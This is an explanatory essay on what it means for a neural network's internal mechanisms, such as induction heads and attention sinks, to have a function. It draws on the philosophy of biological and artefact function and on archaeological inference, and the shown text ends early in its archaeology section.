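# Inferring what a neural network's internal mechanisms are for from their structure

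## What does it mean to say that a circuit "serves" a purpose?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers isolate part of a network and describe what it does, often in terms of purpose. They say that a part "detects" curves, "copies" names or "suppresses" a wrong answer. A well-known example is the induction head, a small mechanism in language models first described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) called it a circuit "whose function is to look back over the sequence" for an earlier instance of the current word. The paper also argued that induction heads "also serve a more expansive function", which is to help the model learn from the text in its input.

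A claim like that can mean four different things:

1. The part performs an operation. It computes a particular output from its inputs, whatever happens to that output afterwards.
2. The part has a causal role. Its operation contributes to some capacity of the whole network, and the claim has to name the capacity.
3. The part has a selected function. One of its effects explains why training formed the part or kept it.
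4. The part belongs to a system with a goal. The whole network steers towards an outcome across changing circumstances, and the part helps it get there.

Going down the list, each claim commits the speaker to more. A part can perform an operation whose result makes no difference to anything downstream. It can make a difference that had nothing to do with why it formed, in which case the difference is a by-product. And training can select a part for a useful effect in a network that has no goals at all. Evidence for an operation is therefore not yet evidence for a role, and so on down. (The order is not a strict ladder. Training may select a part for an effect that the part later loses, and theories of function disagree about such cases.)

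*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts only causal explanations as mechanistic interpretability. It excludes "telic" explanations, which explain a thing by what it is for, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. Under this definition, saying that a circuit "serves" a purpose is either shorthand for describing its operation or causal role, or a claim that needs support from outside the field.

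### The parts of a network

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that then stay fixed. The model uses them to compute other numbers, called activations, from each input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs.

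The models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and a head "attends" to an earlier position when it takes information from there. Feed-forward layers transform the information within a single position. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they analyzed because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

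A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, often as a direction in activation space. Single neurons frequently respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate two-layer networks that express activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A circuit is a set of connected parts said to carry out one identifiable computation.

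Two of these terms already imply a claim about function. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for performing a given task, which makes a causal role part of the definition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means the internal item that encodes a property and sometimes the property itself. Calling the internal item a representation, in the philosophers' sense, means claiming that its function is to encode that property. A researcher who reports "we found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge" may have shown only that some direction is active when the bridge comes up.

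Researchers also intervene on parts of the network to see what changes. Ablation removes or neutralises a part, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while substituting activations from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched part matters to the difference between the two prompts. This test doesn't show which parts handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

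### How an induction head works

Suppose the input tokens are A B C D A. B followed A earlier, which suggests that B will come next. An induction head produces this prediction with the help of another head in an earlier layer.

An attention head does two separable jobs. The weights $W_{QK}$ determine where it attends. For the current position $i$ and each position $j$ no later than $i$, with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the head computes the score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, then converts the scores into shares $a_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$. The weights $W_{OV}$ determine what information it moves to position $i$, where the head adds $\sum_j a_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the vector. The mechanism takes three steps.

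1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 2, which holds B, now also carries the information that A came before it. Position 3 carries the information that B came before it, and so on.
2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, the A at position 5, with the information that the previous-token head left at each position. The match is at position 2, because A preceded the token there. So the head attends to position 2.
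3. The head's $W_{OV}$ weights copy the token at position 2, which is B, into position 5 in a form that raises B's score as the next token.

Two layers are necessary because, until the previous-token head has acted, nothing at position 2 connects it with A, so there is nothing to match. The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it is not a stored table of common word pairs. Elhage and colleagues checked this on random token sequences repeated three times, where statistics about which word usually follows which don't help, and found that the heads still attended to the right places.

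### Four claims about one head

The operation claim is that, given a repeated sequence, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability. This describes the head's behaviour without giving it a use. It is also the best supported of the four claims, though the kind of evidence depends on the size of the model. In two-layer models without feed-forward layers, researchers could trace the mechanism in the weights. That analysis gets much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head there by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Calling a head in a large model an induction head therefore describes only what it does on one artificial kind of input, and it is a further hypothesis that the three-step mechanism produces this behaviour. Even a correct account of the head explains only part of how the model gets from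 input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that an account of the full causal pathway would also have to explain how the model identifies the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to predicting.

The causal-role claim is that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use the text it has already processed without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing prediction error at the 500th token of a text with error at the 50th. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced the improvement between those two points. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

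Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured a different capacity that is also called in-context learning: accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates with ten worked examples. Across 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, this accuracy depended mainly on "function-vector heads", whose output encodes the task that the examples have in common. When the researchers removed induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as little accuracy as when random heads were removed. On the error-based measure, however, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. So the claim that "induction heads serve in-context learning" is neither true nor false until someone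 specifies which capacity is meant, and for larger models the two measures give different answers.

Evidence for a role is firmer when the proposed capacity is narrower. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, ablated the heads that copy individual tokens and found that models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word. This is better evidence of a role than a drop in performance alone, because it shows which ability the models lost and which they kept. More generally, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an ablation establishes causal relevance, meaning that the output depends on the part somehow. To establish a role, researchers have to state the operation they suspect the part performs and derive from it which quantities should change and which should not.

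The selected-function claim is the historical claim that training formed or kept the head because copying after a match reduced the training loss, the measure of prediction error that training drives down. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes, by analogy with natural selection, that in language models generally, a weight configuration's role in minimising the loss determines its function.

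*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) shows how much a mechanism's selected function can differ from its causal role. Sabry and Belz trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters with the same amount of computation, some on natural text only and some with short exercises mixed in that repeated a span of random tokens. The exercises reliably increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve performance on tasks demonstrated in the prompt. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text alone did best on a set of simple tests such as capitalising a word or picking the next item. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer also did the most relative harm in the models trained without the exercises. Sabry and Belz conclude that inducing a mechanism does not make it "load-bearing". The extra copying activity very probably had a selected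 function, because it arose from copying's usefulness on the exercises, but it contributed little to the capacity people usually have in mind when they call induction heads important. Conversely, heads that training selected for literal copying may help with some more abstract task as a by-product.

Finally, someone might say that the induction head serves a goal of the model. If a coding assistant uses induction heads to keep reusing the correct variable name, for example, an observer might say that the heads serve the assistant's goal of producing a working program. The heads cannot establish this, because two-layer toy models also have them and their mechanism can be described without mentioning a goal. Support would have to come from how the whole system behaves. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) cites two behavioural measures from Lee and McShea: persistence, which is whether the system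 returns to its course after a disturbance, and plasticity, which is whether it reaches the same outcome from different starting points. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that internal evidence could ever be enough. It argues that the environment partly defines a goal, so a mouse can be directed towards cheese without having the goal completely encoded inside it.

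### What counts as "structure alone"

Structure here means a trained network's fixed weights and how its parts connect. Strictly, inferring from structure alone means using only this information, without running the network. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) do this by multiplying a head's weights by the matrices that translate tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. The resulting table shows how strongly each token, when the head attends to it, promotes every other token. If the row for "France" ranks "Paris" near the top, and the same holds for enough other countries, they infer that the head maps countries to capitals. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a more restricted setup, in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run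 that network.

Strict readings still need a way to interpret activations because, as Olah argues, a weight only has meaning relative to the activations it connects. Elhelo and Geva have one because their table relates tokens to tokens, which people can read. Nobody has a ready equivalent deep inside a network, between one feed-forward layer and the next.

That is one reason why most work uses "structure" in a looser sense that includes both the weights and the activations recorded while the network runs undisturbed. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) makes the same distinction between weight-based and activation-based interpretability, and notes that activation-based methods need large datasets. Structure in the looser sense therefore also depends on which inputs researchers choose, and that choice is not contained in the weights.

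Evidence from intervention differs from both, even when the intervention is on a weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. On fresh text, the rules held up reliably for about 15% of the nonzero weights in a model trained to have very few of them, and for 0.4% in an ordinary small model. They present the rules as identifying what a weight is used for, but the test measures when removing the weight makes a difference, which is causal relevance.

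Training history is a separate kind of evidence, consisting of the training data, the record of the loss, and saved copies of the network from earlier stages. The weights determine what the network would do on any input and after any ablation, so they contain the information needed to identify operations and causal roles, even if extracting it is difficult in practice. They may not determine selected functions, because two different histories could in principle end in identical weights. Yin and Steinhardt used saved copies to find that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training.

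Archaeologists have long worked with a similar gap. Someone who picks up a flint with one rounded, polished edge has to infer the activity that made it and wore it down, which ended thousands of years ago. They can make the same four kinds of claim: the edge can scrape soft material; it contributed to preparing hides at this camp; its maker shaped it for scraping; the people who used it were getting ready for winter. Each claim needs a linking argument, which connects the observed trace to the behaviour or function inferred from it. Archaeologists since Lewis Binford have called the tested body of such arguments middle-range theory. The parallel is imperfect, because an interpretability researcher can run the network itself and remove pieces of it, while an archaeologist can only make a replica of the flint and try it out on a hide. But the flint had a maker with a use in mind, whereas the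 induction head came out of an automatic procedure for reducing error.

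## What gives a part of a network a function?

A heart has no maker either, but people readily say that it is for pumping blood, and nobody says that it is for making a thumping noise, though the heartbeat causes both. In 1959 the philosopher Carl Hempel asked what distinguishes these two effects. He answered that circulation supplies something the organism needs to work properly, while the noise does not. Philosophers have tested theories of function on the example ever since.

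### Functions as contributions to a capacity

Hempel also wanted a part's function to explain why the part is there, but Cummins (1975) argued in *Functional Analysis* that it can't. An artificial pump would circulate blood too, so from the fact that an animal's blood circulates, one can deduce only that the animal contains something that circulates it, not necessarily a heart. Ernest Nagel had tried to repair the deduction by claiming that the actual part is necessary. Cummins replied that the left kidney has the function of removing waste even though the right one could manage alone. The deeper problem was that what a heart does today cannot have caused that heart to exist.

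Cummins made an exception for artefacts, because a maker's reason for adding a part helps cause its presence. The exception applies only if there was a maker who had that reason. Cummins imagines that a stone fragment fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used its shadow to tell the time for centuries. A visitor who thinks it was designed as a sundial is right about its function but wrong about why it is there.

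On this view, a part's function helps explain what the larger system can do. A part $x$ functions as a $\phi$-er in a system $s$, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to $\psi$, if $x$ can $\phi$ in $s$ and the analysis adequately explains the capacity to $\psi$ partly by citing $x$'s capacity to $\phi$. For example, the heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports material. This is the causal role described in the previous section.

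The noise has no function relative to that analysis. It would have one relative to a doctor's capacity to diagnose a leaking valve, since the doctor listens for it. Cummins accepted that functions are relative in this way, and he dealt with silly cases by treating the value of an analysis as a matter of degree. An analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that the parts' organisation helps explain what the whole can do. One could analyse the body's capacity to make circulatory noise into the small noises of heart, valves and vessels, but that would explain almost nothing. The account of induction explains much more, because neither the previous-token head nor the induction head can continue a repeated sequence alone.

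Most interpretability work uses something close to this notion. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* identifies a component's function with its role in a mechanism, and applies the idea to curve detectors, units in an image classifier that respond to curved edges. Researchers at OpenAI traced the weights leading into these units and found that simple filters combine into lines and lines into curves. They then built the inferred algorithm into a new network from scratch. This account does not depend on how the original curve detectors came about.

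The theory struggles to explain failure. If a part's function is something it can do, then a part that can't do it doesn't have that function, and a heart in cardiac arrest isn't failing at anything. Likewise, an attention head that copies the wrong token on an unusual input isn't making an error, because calling it an error requires a standard based on something other than what the head can currently do.

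### Functions as effects that selection favoured

Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) takes the question "why is it there?" literally. On Wright's formula, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. By this test, pumping blood is a function of the heart. Making noise is not, because although the noise is a consequence of the heart's being there, hearts are not there because they make it.

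Cummins's causal objection was to the claim that a structure exists because of its function. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* explains that a structure can't perform its function until it exists. This is true of any single heart but not of hearts as a lineage, since today's hearts exist because ancestral hearts pumped.

Wright's formula has no condition about lineages, so it applies to some strange cases. Christopher Boorse described a scientist who builds a laser with a leaky gas hose. The leak remains because it releases gas, which knocks the scientist out before anyone can fix the hose. By Wright's formula, releasing gas is the leak's function, but few people would say that it is.

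Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander blocked such cases by requiring a history of selection. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan gave "proper functions" in the first instance to items copied from earlier items, where something the earlier ones did helps explain why the copying continued. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) tied a trait's function to what traits of its type did that caused natural selection to favour the underlying genes. The two differed over what they were defining. Millikan offered a theoretical definition, comparable to defining water as H2O, and Neander an analysis of what modern biologists mean. (William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin published, so neither can be an account of what everyone has always meant by the word.)

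Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists three requirements for a theory of function, and defining functions by selection history meets all three. The theory should separate functions from lucky accidents. Noses help people breathe and hold up their glasses, but only breathing is a function. It should also make sense of biologists citing a function to explain why a trait exists, as when they say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Finally, it should allow for malfunction, so that a broken arm still has its function even though it can't perform it.

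Garson then argues that a trait can have a function without being copied. In the developing brain, some synapses survive and others disappear, partly because of what they do, but synapses don't reproduce in any obvious sense. Garson therefore counts an activity as a function if it caused a trait to be reproduced *or retained* over alternatives within a population. This extension matters for neural networks because weights don't have offspring. However, Garson offers it as a theory of biological function, and it still requires a population.

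Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, recommends using several concepts of function within each discipline. This rejects a division that assigns selected effects to evolutionary biology and causal roles to physiology, neuroscience and presumably interpretability. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, also denies that physiologists use Cummins's notion as originally defined, even when they explain how a body operates. Neander holds that they rely partly on a notion of normal function, which can be a selected function. Interpretability seems to need more than one concept, since the same researchers ask what a head contributes and why the model has it.

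A drawback of the historical view is that two identical things can have different functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the standard case, Donald Davidson's Swampman, who is physically and functionally indistinguishable from an ordinary person but has no evolutionary past. Neural networks provide a less fanciful example. Someone who understands induction heads can write the weights for one by hand. Suppose those weights happen to exactly match the ones that training produced in a small model. Every ablation would give the same result in both networks, but only one head would have a function that came from training.

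### Makers and users

The hand-written head would have a different sort of function, the one its programmer intended. Philosophers of artefacts have long debated how much that intention counts. Beth Preston's *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998) distinguishes an artefact's proper function, which comes from the history of people reproducing that kind of thing for what it does, from its system function, which is what it does in its current setting. Manufacturers first made pipe cleaners for cleaning pipes, but children began twisting them into animals, and manufacturers now make fuzzy coloured ones for that purpose. Making animals was at first only a use for pipe cleaners, and at some point it became a reason for producing more of them. Preston doesn't think a designer's intention is enough to give a brand-new prototype a proper function.

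Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas give designers a larger role. *Technical Functions* (2010) starts from the "use plan", a series of actions in which someone manipulates an object to reach a goal. A person can ascribe a function to the object if two conditions hold. First, the person believes, with justification, that the object has some capacity and that this capacity helps the plan succeed. Second, the people who developed the plan selected the object for that capacity and communicated the plan to others. Someone can therefore improvise a use for an object without giving it a function in the full sense.

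These accounts apply unevenly to a language model. Engineers designed the attention formula and chose the training objective, so both clearly have designers' functions. The induction heads do not, because nobody designed them. People sometimes find a use for an internal part after training, for example by monitoring a feature that becomes active when the model writes insecure code. Like the stone fragment on the mosaic, the feature then has a use, and perhaps a documented use plan, but this is not evidence about why training produced it.

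### By-products

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979) gave biologists their standard warning about inferring function from structure. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which the builders could not avoid once they chose to put a dome on arches. Mosaic artists later filled these spaces with evangelists above figures pouring water. The images fit so well that a visitor might wrongly suppose the architect created the spaces to hold them.

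Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing an organism into traits, inventing a story about what each was for and, when that story failed, inventing another. One of their examples was the human chin, which they attributed to the interaction of two growth fields in the jaw rather than to selection for the chin itself.

A by-product is a feature that exists because of something else and has no selected function of its own, such as the thump of the heart. A by-product can still have a causal role, as the thump does in a doctor's diagnosis, and it can acquire a selected function later if selection starts to preserve it for some effect. This is a real possibility for language models because developers train them in stages. A by-product of learning to predict text may survive later training because it helps the model answer questions.

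### Does gradient descent select?

All of this bears on a network only if training counts as selection, or as something near enough. The basic rule of training is short. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write it as

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of each step. The gradient $\nabla L$ records how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss, then repeats. Simon and colleagues compare this to an object moving through space.

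Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that a process can be selection without a population if a system's features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state resembles the recent ones. For example, spinning all 23 lettered wheels of a combination lock once a second until they spell a given phrase would take about $10^{25}$ years. Fixing each wheel once it shows the right letter reduces this to about ten minutes, with only one lock. Arthur counts training as a case of selection because weights far from the optimum get large updates and weights near it get small ones, so good states persist.

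An obvious objection is that gradient descent doesn't vary the weights at random. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which treats training as artificial selection, calls this the "crucial disanalogy". Arthur replies that selective breeding is also biased, and that including biased search does little harm. That seems right, and randomness may not be needed at all. In ordinary training, the randomness comes mostly from estimating the gradient on a random sample of the data at each step. Using the whole dataset every time would remove that source, and it would be odd if the resulting heads had no functions for that reason.

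Plain gradient descent keeps every change it makes, without checking whether the loss fell. If a step is too large and the loss rises, the next step starts from there. An algorithm that made random changes and discarded the harmful ones would be much closer to natural selection. Gradient descent instead makes each change because the estimated slope of the loss implies that it will help. Cummins noted something similar about designed artefacts, whose parts are there at most because the designer believed they would work. The slope estimate plays the same causal role as the designer's belief. Over thousands of steps, the difference from natural selection shrinks, because a change that turns out badly alters later gradients, which tend to reverse it.

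Another difficulty is that Garson's theory requires a trait to do better than actual alternatives, while training adjusts only one network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) looks for the alternatives inside that network. Large networks start with many random weights, and gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens others. Attention heads are a fairly concrete example. The heads in a layer begin with different random weights, and only a few become induction heads. Once some heads copy well, less of the remaining error comes from failures to copy, so gradient descent pushes the other heads less strongly towards learning the same thing. This resembles the competition between synapses in a developing brain, although a head that loses usually stays in the network and does something else.

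Critics also say that training spreads credit over all the parameters, so that no part earns its place. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2 .$$

Each weight has its own term in the sum, so researchers can calculate a head's share of the improvement by adding up the terms for its weights. The credit is spread widely but unevenly. Most large models use optimisers that rescale each weight's step, which changes the formula but not this conclusion. The shares are hard to interpret because each slope measures the effect of changing one weight while all the others stay fixed. An induction head therefore gets credit for copying only if a previous-token head already supplies the information it needs.

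The shares also belong to weights, but a function claim is about effects. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the relevant distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using the example of a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. Similarly, a change to a head's weights may improve its copying and also shift its output in another way. To say that training selected the head for copying, researchers need to show that the copying accounts for the improvement. They could keep only the copying component of the head's output and check how much of the benefit remains.

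Weight decay, a common addition to training, strengthens the case for retention. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient continually counteracts this. If the two effects balance, shrinking the weight a little further would raise the loss, so the weight persists because of what it does. Without weight decay, a useless weight can stay at its initial value.

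Two other accounts could derive functions from training without calling it selection. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes up the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that three processes can stabilise a behaviour in the way a function requires: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Training looks like the third. The other account uses what Millikan calls derived functions. A chameleon's skin may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, but the pattern still has the function of camouflage because it comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce matching patterns. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports that Garson concedes such functions might cover novel traits. Similarly, people keep using an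 optimiser because it produces weights suited to the data, so those weights might inherit functions from it. On either account, researchers still have to find out which effect mattered.

Philosophers who have recently taken sides mostly care about representation. Williams and colleagues describe the problem as explaining what makes an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Teleosemantic theories explain this by the state's function. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) called it "less clear" whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, and suggested that learning alone might be enough. In a later account of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more definitely that fine-tuning a model for factual accuracy preserves internal states because those states carry information about the world. They make the same claim more tentatively for training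 on text prediction alone, and find it most plausible in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the state of the board helps predict the next legal move.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disagrees, arguing that features from pre-training represent statistics about which words occur together and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals, whose ancestors had to find food and escape danger. Training selects language models for linguistic adequacy, and Cojocariu thinks any connection they have to the world comes from human raters.

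This dispute is largely about what training selects *for*. It hardly affects claims about the induction head, since copying a repeated token helps predict text on any subject, but it matters a great deal to the claim that a feature has the function of tracking whether a statement is true. There is a good case for treating training as a source of functions, as long as nobody infers a part's particular function just from the fact that training produced it.

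### What checkpoints add

Biologists usually have to reconstruct selection from its results, but Simon and colleagues point out that developers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training.

Olsson and colleagues used checkpoints (saved copies of the models) to find when induction heads formed. In models with at least two layers, the heads formed abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, in-context learning improved sharply and the loss curve showed a bump. Many things could change at once during such a transition, so the researchers also altered the architecture to give each position direct access to some information about the previous token, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally never make the transition, now made it, and larger models made it sooner. This is much better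 evidence than the coincidence in time, because it shows that the improvement arrives when induction becomes possible.

In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024), Aaditya Singh and colleagues intervened on small transformers during training. They held chosen parts of the computation at the values those parts would have if they already worked, and observed how this changed the timing of the transition. They traced its abruptness to three interacting subcircuits. They also found that the networks developed several induction heads whose contributions added up, even where one would have been enough for the task. Cummins's point about the second kidney applies here, so each head can have the function even though the network could manage without it.

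A part's history can also distinguish why it formed from why it persists. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh and colleagues gave networks a task with two solutions. The networks saw labelled images followed by a new image to classify. They could copy the label of a matching image in the context or memorise which label went with which class, because the labels stayed the same throughout training. To find out which solution the networks were using, the researchers tested them on contexts where memorised labels didn't help. The networks first learned to use the context, but with much longer training this ability faded, even as the training loss continued to fall. Penalising large weights made the ability last longer.

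What remained of the copying circuit in those networks had once been useful for copying, but whether copying was still its function depends on the theory of function. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) ties function to recent selection, so a trait becomes a vestige once evolution no longer maintains it for its old effect. On that view, a fading circuit loses its function even if nothing has yet dismantled it. Yin and Steinhardt describe heads that changed function instead, starting as induction heads and ending up encoding the task. The original function explains how these heads formed, and the newer one may explain why they stayed.

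In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that the two strategies cooperated as well as competed. The one that eventually won was a hybrid that relied on memorised labels but still needed the right label to appear in the context. It shared subcircuits with the copying strategy, and in their setup copying could emerge quickly only because the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. Some of the machinery that copying used was therefore forming for the hybrid, which nobody could have seen from a single checkpoint taken at the peak of copying.

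A newer approach tries to trace parts of a network back to particular training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this for interpretable units, including induction heads, by estimating how much training examples directly influence a unit. The method leaves out indirect influence. For instance, an example may strengthen a previous-token head, which then makes the induction head more useful. Adding up influence along the whole path makes it hard to tell which head the example affected directly. Similarly, biological traits can evolve together, with the benefit of each depending on the other.

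### A worked dispute: the attention sink

In many language models, a large share of attention heads spend most of their attention on the first token of the text, which is often only a marker for the beginning. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named this the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They tried running models on very long texts while keeping only the most recent tokens in memory, and the models' predictions became much worse once the first tokens dropped out. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, reached about 5,158 for Llama-2-13B. It was 5.40 when they also kept the first four tokens, and 5.60 when they replaced those four with line breaks, so the tokens' content barely mattered.

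By the standard of ablation, then, the sink is vitally important. Researchers have still given three quite different accounts of it.

The oldest account is that the sink lets a head do nothing. A head converts its scores $s_{ij}$ into shares of attention with the softmax formula,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

and these shares always add up to one. A head that looks for repeated names has to attend somewhere even when the text contains none. If it puts nearly all its attention on the first token, and its $W_{OV}$ weights turn that token's vector into something close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the current position. Kevin Clark and colleagues proposed a similar "no-op" in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), for heads that attended to a separator token. Tianyu Guo and colleagues later described a head in Llama 2 that is active on computer code and rests on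 the first token when the text comes from Wikipedia (*Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, 2024).

"No-op" describes what a head does when it attends to a sink, which is to output almost nothing. On this account, sinks also have a function in Cummins's sense, however they arose, because they play a causal role in the network's capacity to apply a head only where it is relevant.

In *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* (2025), Federico Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn attention sinks because sinks slow attention's mixing of information between positions. After many layers of mixing, the vectors at different positions can become too similar, and a small change to one word can spread through the whole text. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt given to Gemma 7B, the disturbance spread further if they had removed the start marker. They also trained small models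 on texts of different lengths and found stronger sinks in those trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rose from about 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to about 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

The claim that sinks exist because they limit mixing relies on the selected-effects theory of function. The Gemma experiment shows that sinks limit mixing, but it can't alone establish that they exist for that reason, just as hearts make noise but don't exist to make it. The training runs are more relevant because they vary the supposed selection pressure and the sinks change in response. But the no-op account predicts much the same result, because a head with nothing to retrieve from the context has more irrelevant tokens to avoid in a longer text. Barbero and colleagues treat the two accounts as compatible, and they may well be, since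 a head that adds nothing also does no mixing.

On the third account, the sink is an artefact of softmax. Zihan Qiu and colleagues, in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), multiplied each head's output by a learned gate between zero and one, computed from the current token. A gated head can shut itself off without attending to any particular token. The average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models performed slightly better. Xiangming Gu and colleagues had already found that models of up to a billion parameters don't develop sinks if their attention shares needn't add up to one (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, 2024).

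Calling the sink an artefact in this sense means calling it a spandrel, which is only partly right. Softmax makes attention shares add up to one, so unwanted attention has to go somewhere, just as arches have to leave a space between them. But softmax doesn't require that attention to collect on one token whose contribution is close to nothing. A head could instead spread it over the whole text, though that would add an average of everything to its output. Training produced the more useful arrangement, so the sink is probably an adaptation to softmax's constraint, much more like the mosaics than the triangular spaces.

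The disappearance of the sink under gating does not count against this. A surgeon can replace a heart with a pump, but that doesn't mean the heart had no function. The gate is what Cummins would call a functional equivalent, and sinks vanish because it leaves them little to do. This supports the no-op account but doesn't rule out Barbero's, since a closed gate also stops mixing. A better test would be to check when the gates close. If they close mainly where a head's preferred pattern is missing, selective action explains the closures. If they close more often in deeper models and longer texts, even where the pattern is present, the need to limit mixing is part of the explanation.

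Sinks have meanwhile acquired functions of the kind that Houkes and Vermaas describe. Xiao and colleagues used their finding to design a procedure for running models on long texts, which keeps the first four tokens in memory so that they can keep serving as sinks. In 2025, OpenAI deliberately built sinks into its open-weight gpt-oss models by giving every head a learned extra term in the denominator of the softmax formula. This term can absorb attention that would otherwise go to tokens.

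## How did archaeologists try to justify the step from remains to behaviour?

Researchers who disagree about what attention sinks are for can change the softmax formula, train another model and see whether the sinks come back. Archaeologists can't rerun the past or watch the people of a Stone Age camp at work, so every claim about what those people did depends on an argument from the things they left. For much of the twentieth century, archaeologists said little about why anyone should accept such arguments.

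Some doubted that the more ambitious arguments could work. In 1954 the British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes ranked, by difficulty, the inferences that can be made from material remains without texts. Inferring how people made things was relatively easy, and inferring how they fed themselves was fairly easy. Their social and political institutions were considerably harder to infer, and their religious life was hardest of all. The ranking, which archaeologists came to call Hawkes's ladder, shows which conclusions deserve less trust but includes no method for improving them.

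The American archaeologist Lewis Binford did most to supply a method for inferring behaviour from remains. In 1968 he wrote that the limits on knowledge of the past came from archaeologists' "methodological naiveté" and were not inherent in the remains (recounted in Gamble 2016, *Lewis Roberts Binford*).

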